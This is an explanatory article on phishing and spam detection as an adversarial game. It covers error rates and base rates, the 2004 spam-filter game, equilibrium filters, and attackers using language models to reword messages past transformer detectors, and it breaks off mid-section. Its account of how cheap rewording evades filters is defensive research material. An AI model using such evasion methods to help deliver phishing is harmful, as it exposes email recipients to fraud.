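# Phishing detection as a game: how accurate a transformer-based detector can be against an attacker who adapts

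## Phishing detectors, their errors and the attacker who adapts

In phishing, an attacker poses as a trusted party such as a bank or employer, usually by email, to get the recipient to give up a password, open a file or send money. One definition in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, is "Tricking individuals into disclosing sensitive personal information through deceptive computer-based means", which leaves out fraud that seeks a payment directly. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) counts about 7.6 billion phishing emails between April and June 2026.

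The filters that companies and email providers run on incoming mail include a detector, which labels each message as phishing or legitimate. When attackers notice that their messages aren't getting through, they change them. Defenders then retrain the detector on the new messages, and the attackers change them again. Researchers in adversarial classification, a field that grew out of a 2004 model of a spam filter and a spammer, treat this contest as a game and study how accurate the detector can remain. The answer may have changed recently because many detectors are now transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, and attackers can use a language model to reword a message for a fraction of a cent.

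### What a filter can look at

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, divide a phishing message into a pretext (the invented situation or identity), a requested action, cues that push the reader to comply, and a means of taking that action, such as a link. The first three are matters of wording, and most of the defences against machine-written phishing that the paper catalogues analyse only the text.

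A filter can also examine links, for instance their length, how random their characters look and how many unusual symbols they contain. It can check the sender's identity with two standard tests, SPF, which checks whether the sending server has permission to send for its domain, and DKIM, which checks a cryptographic signature from the domain. It can also use sending history, such as whether this address has written to this recipient before.

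Any of these signals can be missing. On 1 June 2026, according to Microsoft, one attacker reached more than 67,000 people at over 42,000 organisations in under three hours. The messages passed SPF and DKIM because the attacker had set up both for the sending domain. These tests verify the domain, not the honesty of its owner. The messages contained no malicious link or attachment and asked only for a reply, so a filter could use only the wording, the mismatch between an executive's name and an unrelated domain, and any history the domain had. The wording can also reveal very little. In business email compromise, where the attacker impersonates a colleague or manager to divert money, 87–92% of first messages that quarter were generic openers, and the fraudulent request came later in the conversation.

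### How a transformer turns a message into a score

Transformer-based detectors come in two forms. The first is a smaller model that has already learned general patterns of language, which engineers fine-tune by training it further on labeled messages. *AURA* (Berjawi, Fahs and Khatoun, 2026) describes one in enough detail to follow a message through it, though the labels are spam and legitimate, with phishing counted as spam.

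Software joins the subject line to the body, strips the formatting and splits the text into at most 256 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. DistilBERT, a compact transformer, represents each token as a list of numbers. Each layer updates those numbers using the other tokens in the message, so "account" beside a bank's name gets a different representation from "account" in a travel story. An extra token at the front of the sequence collects a summary of the whole. A small final network, the classification head, combines that summary with a risk score for the links and outputs a probability between 0 and 1. Berjawi and colleagues average this probability with the link risk score and flag the message if the result is at least 0.5. That threshold can be changed, and a higher one blocks less legitimate mail but lets more phishing through.

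The second form is a large language model that is given an instruction instead of being trained for the task. The operator sends it the message and asks for a label, often with a confidence. In *JEV vs. LLMs* (Malik, Ahmad and Khalid, 2026), a confidence of 0.95 in "phishing" becomes a phishing probability of 0.95, and the same confidence in "legitimate" becomes 0.05. The model writes this number as text, and the number can be inaccurate. When Malik and colleagues grouped messages by stated probability, the probabilities from the three language models they tested differed from the actual share of phishing by 16 to 22 percentage points on average. The models saw only the sender, the subject line and some summary fields, so they may do better with the message body.

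The three language models cost between $0.03 and $0.10 per thousand messages. Microsoft (2025) screens an average of five billion emails a day, which would cost roughly $160,000 to $500,000 a day at those prices. Designs like that of Berjawi and colleagues reduce this cost by using a cheap link classifier for clear cases and running the transformer only on messages that are ambiguous or contain no links.

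### Two kinds of error, and why accuracy hides them

A phishing detector's false negative rate is the share of phishing messages it lets through, and its false positive rate is the share of legitimate messages it flags as phishing. How much each rate matters in practice depends on the base rate, the share of incoming mail that is phishing. Accuracy, the share of all messages classified correctly, combines these three quantities into one number. When phishing is rare, accuracy mostly reflects how the detector handles legitimate mail.

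If 1% of 1,000,000 messages are phishing, a detector with a 5% false negative rate and a 0.1% false positive rate misses 500 of the 10,000 phishing messages and wrongly flags 990 of the 990,000 legitimate ones. That makes 1,490 errors and an accuracy of 99.85%. If attackers then find wording that raises the false negative rate to 50%, ten times as much phishing gets through, but accuracy falls by less than half a percentage point.

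| Detector | Phishing missed | Legitimate mail flagged | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before attackers adapt | 500 | 990 | 99.85% | 97.45% |
| After attackers adapt | 5,000 | 990 | 99.40% | 74.95% |
| Flags nothing at all | 10,000 | 0 | 99.00% | 50.00% |

Balanced accuracy is one minus the average of the two error rates, so a detector that guesses at random, or one that flags nothing, scores 50%. The attack clearly lowers this score. But balanced accuracy weights the two error rates equally, even though legitimate messages far outnumber phishing ones. If 1% of a million messages are phishing, one extra percentage point of false negatives means 100 more missed messages, while one extra point of false positives means 9,900 more blocked ones.

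*MultiPhishGuard* (2025) reports a 1.63% false negative rate, a 5.13% false positive rate and 95.73% accuracy for RoBERTa, a fine-tuned transformer. Its balanced accuracy is 96.6%, close to the 97.45% of the imaginary detector above. These figures imply that about a quarter of the test messages were phishing. On the million messages with a 1% base rate, the same error rates would catch 9,837 phishing messages and wrongly flag about 50,800 legitimate ones, so about five in six flagged messages would be harmless.

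The share of flagged messages that really are phishing is called precision. The number of correct flags for each wrong one equals

[base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − false negative rate) ÷ false positive rate].

In the first row of the table this comes to about 9.6 correct flags per wrong one. If the base rate falls to a tenth of its value, the false positive rate must fall by about the same factor to keep the same precision. Experiments show the effect. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a set that was half phishing, and it labelled 95% of the messages correctly. On a set with 10% phishing, its precision was between 58% and 76%, depending on the instruction. These figures are rough because the set held only 20 phishing messages. On *PhreshPhish* (2025), a benchmark of phishing websites, every model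 also did worse as the base rate dropped from 5% towards 0.05%.

One per cent is a reasonable round figure for the base rate of phishing in the example, though perhaps a little low. Setting Microsoft's 7.6 billion phishing messages a quarter against five billion emails a day gives about 1.7%, but the two figures come from different years and may not count the same mail. Cloudflare (2025), which also filters email, found more than 5% of the messages it analysed to be malicious, a wider category than phishing. The rate also changes over time. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) for the third quarter reports a sharp rise in phishing at the quarter's end.

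Stefan Axelsson described this trap, the "base-rate fallacy", in 2000 for systems that detect network break-ins. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that it was still a problem. Most machine-learning systems in that field raised false alarms on around one harmless event in a hundred, and the rare exception had a rate of one in a thousand, so the 0.1% in the example is good by comparison. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision along with the share of attacks caught, and discussing false positives in terms of the workload they create.

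Vendors do not always follow the advice. Cohen (2025), in *Microsoft Defender for Office 365's Language AI for Phish*, announced a language model with "over 99.99% accuracy" that blocks a million phishing emails a day, but gave neither its false-positive rate nor its false-negative rate. It is also unclear which messages the accuracy figure covers. If it covered all five billion a day, the model could make up to 500,000 errors daily, and nobody outside Microsoft could tell whether those were missed attacks or lost legitimate mail.

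### An attacker who responds to the detector

All email changes over time as companies launch products, tax season comes round and people pick up new phrases. Engineers call this drift and deal with it by retraining on recent messages. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) points out that methods for drift fall short against an attacker because they do not account for changes that depend on the classifier itself. An adaptive attacker changes messages in response to the detector in use. Early spammers added innocent words and broke up suspicious ones with punctuation, then moved on to other tricks once filters caught those.

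An error rate measured on last month's mail may be a poor guide to next month's. Suppose a detector misses 5% of phishing messages and, unrealistically, that each new version of a message has an independent 5% chance of getting through. An attacker who sends 14 versions then has a better than even chance that at least one arrives. Real versions of one message resemble each other, so their chances are linked, and some messages may never get through in any wording. Still, once attackers can search for versions that work, the average miss rate on their past messages is the wrong measure.

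In game theory, a best response is the move that gives a player the best result, given what the other player does. Suppose a driver parks without paying on one of two streets each day, and a warden has time to check only one. Free parking is worth $6 to the driver on High Street and $4 on Station Road, which is further from the shops. A ticket cancels the gain, and the warden wants the driver to gain as little as possible. If the warden always checks High Street, the driver's best response is to park on Station Road. The warden's best response is then to check Station Road, so the driver goes back to High Street, and the cycle can repeat forever.

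A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing alone. This game has no equilibrium in which each side always picks the same street, but it has one in mixed strategies, where each side chooses at random with fixed probabilities. If the warden checks High Street on 60% of days, the driver expects $2.40 from either street (40% of $6, or 60% of $4), so switching gains nothing. If the driver uses High Street on 40% of days, the warden also cannot gain by switching.

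The outcome also depends on who moves first. In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a strategy and the other sees it before responding. A warden who has to publish a fixed route does best to pick High Street, which leaves the driver $4 a day on Station Road. A warden who can publish only the odds, and keep each day's street secret, holds the driver to $2.40 a day. A company that installs a detector and leaves it unchanged for a month is like the warden with the fixed route, because attackers can learn from which messages arrive. When the company retrains on the attackers' latest messages, the attackers have moved first and the company responds.

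### Do the old guarantees still hold?

Much of the theory was developed for filters that count words. Such a filter gives each word a weight and adds up the weights, so it is fairly easy to work out which changes would help an attacker most and how much effort they would take. Under assumptions like these, researchers could prove guarantees about how well a detector does when the attacker responds. But a transformer has no fixed weight per word, and a language model can replace nearly all of a message's wording at once with almost no effort. The main question here is whether the guarantees still hold under these conditions.

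*Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection* (Ahmed and Pourmoafi, 2026) compares a word-counting filter with DistilBERT, both trained on the same collection of emails. On ordinary test mail, the filter scored 98.59% and DistilBERT 99.04%. On 275 messages that automated tools had altered by swapping words and characters, the filter scored 64.00% and DistilBERT 63.64%, a difference of one email. On these results alone, the transformer appears to give no extra protection against such changes.

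Of the 275 altered messages, 112 were legitimate, and DistilBERT wrongly flagged 85 of these, which accounts for most of its errors. A phisher can't alter other people's legitimate mail, so those errors have little to do with evasion. On phishing alone, DistilBERT's false negative rate rose from 1.2% to 9.2%, and the word-counting filter's rose from 1.3% to 12.9%. Both increases are serious, but much smaller than the headline result suggests. The attack was also not adaptive, because the altered messages came from a collection that other researchers had published in 2023, before these two detectors existed.

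Theory can show what follows if the attacker and defender behave as a model assumes. Laboratory experiments can measure how much a particular kind of rewriting raises a particular detector's error rates. Trials on people can test whether a reworded message still persuades anyone. Data from deployed filters can show what attackers actually send, to the extent that the filters' operators notice and publish it.

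## The 2004 game between a spam filter and a spammer

The 2004 model by Dalvi and colleagues that started the field is about spam, but the mathematics would be the same for phishing. A sender wants a message delivered, a filter scores it, and changing the message reduces the sender's gain.

### What each side gains and pays

The model treats a message as a list of features, written x. In the simplest case, each word in the vocabulary is a feature, with the value 1 if the message contains the word and 0 if it doesn't. The spammer can replace a spam message x with an altered version x′, and the filter receives only x′. Legitimate mail arrives unaltered.

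In the experiments, the defender earns 1 point for every correct label, loses 1 for every spam message that gets through, and loses 10 for every legitimate message the filter blocks. Dalvi and colleagues repeated the experiments with that last penalty set to 100 and 1,000. The model also deducts points for each feature the defender measures. This deduction is close to zero for email, but it would matter in counter-terrorism, where finding out a fact about someone takes staff and equipment.

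The spammer earns 20 points for each spam message that gets through and nothing for one that doesn't. Changing a message x into x′ has a cost, W(x, x′), which is the sum of the costs of the individual changes and is zero if the message is left alone. The cost can include losses other than money, such as when a spammer alters an email so much that it no longer sells the product.

Each side tries to get the highest average over all the mail:

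defender: average of [points for the label given to x′]

spammer: average of [points for the label given to x′ − W(x, x′)]

These aims aren't exact opposites. A blocked legitimate message costs the defender 10 points, and the spammer gains nothing from it.

Dalvi and colleagues thought a Nash equilibrium too hard to compute in general, so they settled for a sequence of moves. The defender trains the filter as if nobody were trying to evade it. The spammer finds the best response to that filter, and the defender then computes the best response to the spammer. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), a thesis, calls this approach "forward myopic" because each side responds to the last move without looking ahead. In this game, each side knows the other's payoffs and costs, and the spammer knows the filter exactly.

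### The score and the threshold

The filter is naive Bayes, the standard method for spam at the time. Training it means counting how often each word turns up in spam and in legitimate mail. If a word is ten times as common in spam, its presence adds the logarithm of ten to a message's score. The whole score, called the log-odds, is

log-odds(x) = log [P(+) ÷ P(−)] + the sum over all features of log [P(xᵢ|+) ÷ P(xᵢ|−)]

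Here + stands for spam and − for legitimate mail, and P(xᵢ|+) is the share of spam in which feature i has the value xᵢ. Adding the terms is correct only if words occur independently of each other within each kind of mail. They don't, which is why the method is called "naive", but it works well anyway.

Blocking a legitimate message instead of delivering it turns a gain of 1 into a loss of 10, a difference of 11. Blocking a spam message turns a loss of 1 into a gain of 1, a difference of 2. So the filter should block a message only if it is more than 11 ÷ 2 = 5.5 times as likely to be spam as legitimate. If the loss for blocking a legitimate message is 1,000 instead of 10, this threshold rises to 500.5. A message's gap is its log-odds of being spam minus the logarithm of the threshold, and the filter blocks every message with a gap above zero.

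### The cheapest disguise

Suppose a spam message scores 3.0 above the filter's threshold, and the spammer can add only three innocent words. They lower the score by 1.5, 1.2 and 0.8, and each costs 1 point. The best two lower it by 2.7, which isn't enough. All three lower it by 3.5, which puts the message 0.5 below the threshold at a cost of 3 points. A spammer who earns 20 points from a delivered message adds the words and nets 17 points. A spammer who earns 2 points would lose a point by adding them, so they send the message unchanged and the filter blocks it.

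In general, the spammer looks for the set of changes with the lowest total cost whose total effect on the score is at least as large as the gap. Each feature can be given at most one new value. Dalvi and colleagues call the resulting set the minimum cost camouflage. The spammer uses it if it costs less than delivery would earn, and otherwise leaves the message unchanged.

When every word costs the same, the spammer can add the most effective words first until the message passes. Unequal costs make the problem harder. Suppose longer words cost more and the gap is again 3.0. One long word lowers the score by 3.1 and costs 1.4, while two short words lower it by 1.6 and 1.5 and cost 0.6 each. The long word is the most effective, but the two short words also close the gap and cost 1.2 together. Finding the lowest-cost set of words is a form of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, so no known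 method is fast on every large case. Rounding the scores to whole steps makes the problem manageable. A program can then consider one feature at a time, record the lowest cost of reducing the score by each number of steps, and reuse those results. The calculation took under 5 milliseconds per email with a cost per word, and about half a second with a cost per character.

The same rule shows which spam messages will stay blocked. If no change lowers the score by more than 1.5 per point spent, a spammer with 20 points to gain can't profitably lower it by 30, so a message with a gap above 30 stays blocked.

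### How the filter recomputes its odds

Now the defender moves again, knowing all this. The spammer has no influence on what legitimate mail looks like or on how much spam people write. The only quantity that changes is P(x′|+), the probability that a spam message arrives looking like x′. There are two ways this can happen. The spammer may have written something else whose cheapest disguise is x′, or may have written x′ itself and had no reason to change it. So the new probability is

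P_A(x′|+) = the sum of P(x|+) over every other x that the spammer would turn into x′, plus P(x′|+) if the spammer would leave x′ alone

The spammer leaves x′ alone if the old filter already delivers it, or if disguising it would cost too much.

In the example, the disguised message is 0.5 below the threshold of 5.5 to 1 in log-odds, so its odds of being spam are about 3.3 to 1 and the old filter lets it through. Suppose each of the three innocent words occurs in a tenth of ordinary spam, independently of the others. If the spammer added nothing, only one in a thousand spam messages with this sales pitch would contain all three. But the spammer now adds whichever are missing, so every spam message with this pitch contains all three. The message x′ is therefore 1,000 times as common in spam as the old filter's figures imply, which raises the odds to about 3,300 to 1. The undisguised message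 had odds of only 110 to 1, so the disguise has made it easier to catch.

Checking every possible original would take far too long. Dalvi and colleagues prove that if x′ is the cheapest disguise for some original, it is also the cheapest disguise for every message partway between the two. The filter can therefore undo one change at a time and count only the originals this produces. In the example there are three, each with one word missing and each nine times as common in spam as x′. Counting only these gives odds of about 93 to 1, which is an underestimate but still far above 5.5. The shortcut worked well in the experiments.

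The formula can make the new filter deliver undisguised messages that the old filter would have blocked. If a worthwhile disguise was available for such a message, a rational spammer would have used it, so the undisguised version gets a probability of zero among spam. Dalvi and colleagues point out that this helps legitimate senders whose mail happens to look like spam. But it also lets through spam from a spammer who doesn't adapt, and they report no test of the new filter on unaltered spam.

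### What happened on real email

The main test used Ling-Spam, a public collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The simulated spammer could add up to 20 words, add words totaling up to 200 characters, or replace up to 20 words with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. The results below are for a penalty of 10 for each blocked legitimate message.

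| What the spammer does | Spam missed, ordinary filter | Spam missed, adversary-aware filter | Legitimate mail blocked, ordinary / aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not reported | 2 / not reported |
| Adds words, priced per word | 481 | 93 | 2 / 0 |
| Adds words, priced per character | 477 | 94 | 2 / 0 |
| Swaps synonyms | 408 | 164 | 2 / 1 |

The ordinary filter misses about a fifth of the spam even when nobody tries to evade it, because the payoffs set a high bar for blocking a message. When the spammer adds words, the filter misses all the spam, and the defender's average payoff falls from 0.93 points per message to 0.66, slightly below the 0.67 that delivering everything would earn. The adversary-aware filter brings the average back up to 0.94. It misses 93 spam messages, presumably nearly the same ones that got past the ordinary filter before the spammer adapted, which the spammer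 had no reason to change.

Synonyms are a weaker attack, since 73 messages still fail to get through, but they are harder to defend against. The aware filter misses a third of the spam, and with the false-alarm penalty at 1,000 it misses 229 messages, almost half. Dalvi and colleagues don't explain why synonyms are harder. A likely reason is that padding leaves the sales pitch intact, so the filter can discount the added words, whereas a synonym swap removes the suspicious word itself. Of the three tests, this one is closest to what a language model does when it rewords a message, and the defence recovers least in it.

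The collection also makes the method look a little better than it would on ordinary mail. Mail from a linguistics list is more uniform in topic than an ordinary inbox, so some words are unusually good evidence that a message is legitimate. That helps the filter, though it probably also gives the spammer a short list of very effective words to add. The filter raised no false alarms in 2,412 messages, but the true rate could still be about one in 800, which would be a serious problem at a base rate of 1%.

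On a second collection, where more than half the messages were spam, the ordinary filter's average payoff under attack fell below zero. The aware filter still caught a large share of the spam.

### Round after round

Dalvi and colleagues then continued the game over repeated rounds. In each round, the spammer trains a surrogate, a new naive Bayes filter that learns from the current filter's decisions. The spammer finds the disguises that take the least effort to get past the surrogate and applies them to the original spam, and the defender responds with the adversary-aware calculation. The surrogates performed about as well as the filters they imitated.

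The aware filter beat plain naive Bayes in every round, but the game never settled. With word-adding on Ling-Spam, the defender's average payoff kept alternating between two values because the spammer kept changing which innocent words to add. Suppose the spammer pads every message with "syntax" and "phonology", which hardly ever occur in spam. That round's spam is then full of these words, so the next surrogate no longer classifies them as innocent, and the spammer switches to others. Once the spam no longer contains them, they look innocent again and the spammer goes back to them. This is the same kind of cycle as the driver and the warden with their two streets.

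Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, proved that cycles like this can go on forever. They study a linear classifier, which adds up weights as a word-counting filter does, and an attacker who can shift every feature by a fixed amount. Suppose a feature averages 0.2 in spam and −0.2 in legitimate mail, and the attacker can shift it by 0.5. The classifier gives the feature a positive weight, so the attacker pushes it down to −0.3 in spam. After retraining, the classifier treats low values as a sign of spam, so the attacker pushes the feature up to 0.7, and the weight turns positive again. With enough weak features like this, the classifier never converges. In the proof the attacker also shifts the harmless class, which a spammer can't do, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to spam, but the mechanism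 is very similar.

The 2004 defence had trouble partly because each new surrogate learned only from the current round, and so lost the earlier padding. In *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016) keep every past disguise in the training set and stop when a simulated attacker finds no new one. This has to end if the number of possible messages is finite, and it took 5 to 20 rounds in their experiments on spam and handwritten digits. The classifier's training loss, a measure of its errors on the whole training set, is then an upper limit on its loss against the simulated attacker's best disguises of the same messages. The limit no longer holds if the defender throws old disguises away, or if real attackers search better than the simulated one.

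### What the filter's win depends on

The adversary-aware filter is optimal only against a spammer who believes that the old filter is still running. The defender moves last against a predictable opponent, so it should do well. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, make the same criticism, that each player can adapt only once. If the spammer got another turn with full knowledge of the new filter, the 93 missed messages could become several hundred, and sending the original spam unaltered might be enough to achieve that. The repeated game doesn't settle this question, because its spammer still models the filter as plain naive Bayes.

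The game also assumes that each player knows a lot about the other. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, call it unrealistic to assume that the attacker knows the filter perfectly, since real attackers have to learn about it by experiment. The assumption about the defender is just as doubtful. To work out which original messages could have become x′, the defender has to know what each change costs the spammer and what a delivered message is worth.

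Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, drop that requirement. Their defender draws typically 1,000 plausible spammers with different gains, costs and beliefs about the filter, and computes what each would send. The weight on P(x|+) in the formula is then the share who would turn x into x′, whereas in the 2004 version it is either zero or one. In one test, the simulated spammer's beliefs about being caught differed from what the defender assumed, and the version with fixed assumptions got worse while theirs stayed above 87% accuracy.

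They also tried a spammer who adds at most two words. On Ling-Spam and on a set of emails from the energy company Enron, the ordinary filter missed all of the spam. Their filter missed 5.7% on Ling-Spam and 30.5% on the Enron emails, where it also blocked 13.2% of the legitimate messages, too many for any email provider to accept. Because most of the simulated spammers add a word, the formula still gives undisguised spam too little weight, though no longer zero.

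Many later models charge the attacker for every feature that differs from the original message. In *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, Li and Vorobeychik point out that this overstates the attacker's cost when one feature can stand in for another. For example, replacing "money" with "cash" changes two features but keeps the meaning. When they charged only for the cheapest substitute, the attacker's costs on Enron emails fell significantly, and they fell further as the number of substitutes grew. The 2004 synonym test avoids the worst of this problem because it charged one point per swap. Li and Vorobeychik also found that a filter that uses few words is easier to evade, so a defender should use more words than accuracy on ordinary mail would suggest.

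### When changes cost almost nothing

Now that language models can do the rewording, the interesting case is W close to zero.

A spammer who gains 20 points when a message passes and loses 1 point per change can make about 20 changes before the gain is used up. If each change loses only 0.01 points, the limit is about 2,000. In the example above, a message with a gap over 30 was safe, but with the smaller loss per change the gap would have to be over 3,000. The spammer is then unlikely to give up, and the ordinary filter misses every spam message that the spammer can turn into a version that passes. On Ling-Spam, adding 20 words was already enough to do this for all 481 spam messages.

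If all prices fall by the same factor, the adversary-aware filter keeps winning in the model, however low they go. The cheapest disguise for each message stays the cheapest, so the filter can still work out where each message will end up. This assumes that the spammer always picks the cheapest disguise, even when the next cheapest is almost the same price. At 0.01 per change, a spammer who picks at random among a hundred disguises might give up a few hundredths of a point out of 20. The extra probability that gave the example its odds of 3,300 to 1 is then spread over a hundred different messages, and with enough of them each one looks no more suspicious than before.

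If changing a message costs the attacker nothing, no disguise is cheaper than another. Lowd and Meek note that if every message costs the attacker the same, every message that passes the filter is optimal, and the attacker doesn't need to search. The shortcut that Dalvi and colleagues prove doesn't cover this case, because they assume that every change costs something.

Without penalties for changing a message, the spammer is still limited to the reachable messages, meaning the versions that would still serve the purpose. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2025) shows that without this limit, the simulated attacker produces either nonsense or mail identical to legitimate mail, which no longer carries the scam. The paper compares two rewrites of the same spam sentence, a close paraphrase and a string of meaningless letters. The letters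 did better against a small classifier, so an attacker model with no limits would choose them, even though they would not sell anything.

To fix this, Benfield and colleagues require the altered message to stay close to the original. They convert both messages to lists of numbers with BERT, an early transformer, and compare the directions of the two lists, with 1 meaning the same direction. The paraphrase scored 0.992 and the letters 0.735, so a minimum of, say, 0.9 would allow the paraphrase and exclude the letters. Classifiers trained against the restricted attacker did better on average than those trained against an unrestricted one. Choosing the minimum is partly guesswork because defenders rarely have earlier versions of a spam message to compare, so Benfield and colleagues suggest trying a range of values.

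### The equilibrium theorem and the open questions

Theorem 2.1 of the 2004 paper covers something close to this case. It assumes that, for any two messages x and x′, the spammer either can turn x into x′ at a cost of 1 or can't do it at all. Dalvi and colleagues state, omitting the proof for lack of space, that this version of the game always has a Nash equilibrium, and that a computer can find it in time polynomial in the number of possible messages. The assumption is crude for a spammer who pads messages word by word. It fits a spammer who uses a language model rather well, because rewriting three hundred words takes about as much effort as rewriting three, and what matters is whether the result still makes the pitch.

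The difficulty is the number of possible messages. Ten yes-or-no words allow 1,024 of them, and a thousand words allow about 10³⁰¹. The calculation also needs the exact probability of every message. More general prices make the problem harder still, because a filter assigns a label to each possible message, so even ten words allow 2¹⁰²⁴ different filters. Dalvi and colleagues also doubted that an equilibrium would be much use in practice, since it assumes an opponent who plays perfectly and offers no guidance against one who doesn't. The theorem also doesn't establish how much spam gets through at the equilibrium, which a defender would most like to know.

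They left open the general questions of when equilibria exist, what they look like, and whether repeated play reaches them. Their many other open questions included how a spammer should act when it knows the filter is adversary-aware, and how the defender should respond. They also asked how to play without knowing the other side's costs or against an opponent who makes mistakes, and what happens when there are several spammers or when an attacker tries to cause false alarms. They expected people to remain involved, for instance by adding new features between rounds, and wanted to make that work as easy as possible.

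They also hoped to extend the method to other classifiers, such as decision trees and support vector machines. Extending it to a transformer is a large step because the camouflage calculation relies on each word having a fixed weight, which a transformer lacks. The defender's reply also needs P(x|+), the probability of each possible spam message, which naive Bayes supplies, unlike a detector that only outputs a score.

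## Equilibrium models: what accuracy survives when both sides adapt fully

The 2004 game stops after each side has adapted once, and its repeated version never settled. Later researchers looked for an equilibrium, where neither the detector nor the attacker gains by adapting again. Some kept the usual kind of filter and asked which weights to choose. Others let the defender use any rule and found that the best rule blocks some messages at random.

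### Choosing weights for a sender who reacts

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, model a game between a spam filter and one "sender", who stands for everybody who writes email, honest or not. The filter's score is a weighted sum of numbers that describe the message, such as which words it contains, and a positive score means spam. Each side wants the lowest total cost. When all messages count equally, the costs are:

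detector's cost = average over messages of [penalty for misjudging the altered message] + ρ_d × ½ (sum of squared weights)

sender's cost = average over messages of [penalty for a high score on the altered message] + ρ_s × average of ½ (distance moved)²

The distance moved is how far the altered message's numbers are from the original's, so a large ρ_s penalizes changes heavily. The term with ρ_d penalizes large weights, which is a standard way to keep a filter from relying too much on quirks of its training mail.

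The filter commits to its weights, and the sender sees them before changing anything. This fits an attacker who can probe the filter. Optimising the filter against a sender who is also optimising is very hard in general, but Brückner and Scheffer prove that here the sender's best response is simple. The sender moves each message in the direction that lowers its score fastest. In the simplest version, where the sender's penalty is the score itself, every score falls by

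(sum of squared weights) ÷ ρ_s

Suppose two words have weights of 0.3 and 0.4, so a message with both scores 0.7 and the squared weights add up to 0.25. If ρ_s is 1, the sender lowers the score to 0.45 and the filter still catches the message. If ρ_s is 0.01, the score falls by 25 and the message passes. Because the drop is predictable, training can compensate by requiring a wider safety margin for spam than for legitimate mail.

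The theorem assumes that some real message exists for any list of numbers the sender wants. In the example with ρ_s at 0.01, that message would have to contain −29 copies of one word and −39 of the other. The model also assumes the sender cares about the size of the score, but a phisher only cares whether the message arrives. If the filter divided all its weights by 100, it would make the same decisions on unaltered mail, but the modelled sender would almost stop changing messages, while a real phisher would keep changing them.

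### When the sender cannot see the filter

*Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) keeps the same costs but has both sides choose at once, which is closer to the position of a provider that keeps its filter secret. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, which may not be unique. If the provider plays its half of one equilibrium and the sender the other half of another, both can do arbitrarily badly, so the provider can rely on the equilibrium only if it is unique. Kanzow found a mistake in the proof of a 2009 theorem about this, and the 2012 paper replaces it.

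At least one equilibrium exists if the penalties are smooth and bowl-shaped and each side's possible moves form a bounded set without gaps. It is unique under some further conditions. The two sides' penalties must curve by the same amount, which holds if one is the mirror image of the other. The sender's cost of changing one message must not depend on the changes to other messages, unless both sides give each message the same importance. Finally, ρ_d and ρ_s must be large enough. For a filter based on logistic regression, a standard way to turn a weighted sum into a probability, with all messages counting equally, it is enough that

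ρ_d ≥ 1 ÷ ρ_s

To guarantee a single equilibrium, each side's own penalty has to outweigh the effect of the other side's move. If rewriting gets easier and the attacker's penalty ρ_s falls from 1 to 0.01, the filter's penalty ρ_d has to rise from 1 to 100, and the filter can no longer put much weight on any feature. The condition is stricter than necessary. When Brückner and colleagues violated it by a factor of up to four, runs from random starting points still reached the same equilibrium. With larger violations, some runs failed to converge or reached different equilibria.

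### Tests on later email

Nobody knows whether real spammers play an equilibrium strategy, so Brückner and colleagues first simulated a spammer who does. They trained ordinary logistic regression and the equilibrium version on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages. They scored both with the F-measure, which combines precision with the share of spam caught and is 1 for a perfect filter.

| Collection | Unaltered mail: ordinary | Unaltered mail: equilibrium | Altered mail: ordinary | Altered mail: equilibrium |
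|---|---|---|---|---|
| An email provider, 2007–2010 | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists, 1999–2006 | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| The researchers' own mail, 2005–2010 | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC, a public test set, 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

On the provider's mail, the equilibrium filter loses 3.3 points if nobody adapts and gains 1.3 if the sender does, so it is worth using only if the chance of facing a sender who adapts is above about 70%. On the mailing lists, the break-even chance is about 14%. The simulated sender added 22.5 words to the average spam message in the provider's mail and removed 31.2, but made fewer than two changes to the average legitimate message. Honest senders can also change their messages in this model, but they have little reason to.

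Both papers also tested the filters on real email that arrived after the training messages. They split the later mail in each collection into 20 periods, which gives 80 comparisons. The 2012 equilibrium filter did significantly better than ordinary logistic regression in 59 and worse in 5. The best of the 2011 filters did better in 57 and worse in 5. Compared with an earlier Nash filter, that 2011 filter did better in 16 and worse in 14, so letting the modeled sender see the filter made little difference in these tests. The assumptions about the sender's aims mattered more. A filter that assumes the sender only wants to hurt it as much as possible did better than the Nash filter in 2 comparisons and worse in 57.

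These are good results, but the tests show how well the method copes with change over time, not with someone attacking it directly, because the spam in the collections came from people reacting to other filters. The advantage also shrank as the training set grew from 50 to 3,200 emails, and a modern detector may train on far more. You also can't tell from the F-measure how much legitimate mail a filter blocks, which decides whether a provider could use it.

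### Why the detector has to randomise

Dritsoula and colleagues put no limits on the form of the detector. It can be any rule that flags some messages and not others. Let v stand for everything the detector measures about a message. The attacker chooses v and receives

R(v), minus c_d if the detector flags the message

where R(v) is the reward from sending that message and c_d is the cost of being caught. The defender receives

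−(attacker's payoff) − [(1 − p) ÷ p] × c_fa × (share of normal messages flagged)

Here p is the base rate and c_fa is the cost of a false alarm. The factor (1 − p) ÷ p is the number of normal messages per attack, which is 99 at a base rate of 1%. Normal senders don't react to the detector. They send each message v with a fixed probability P_N(v), which both players know.

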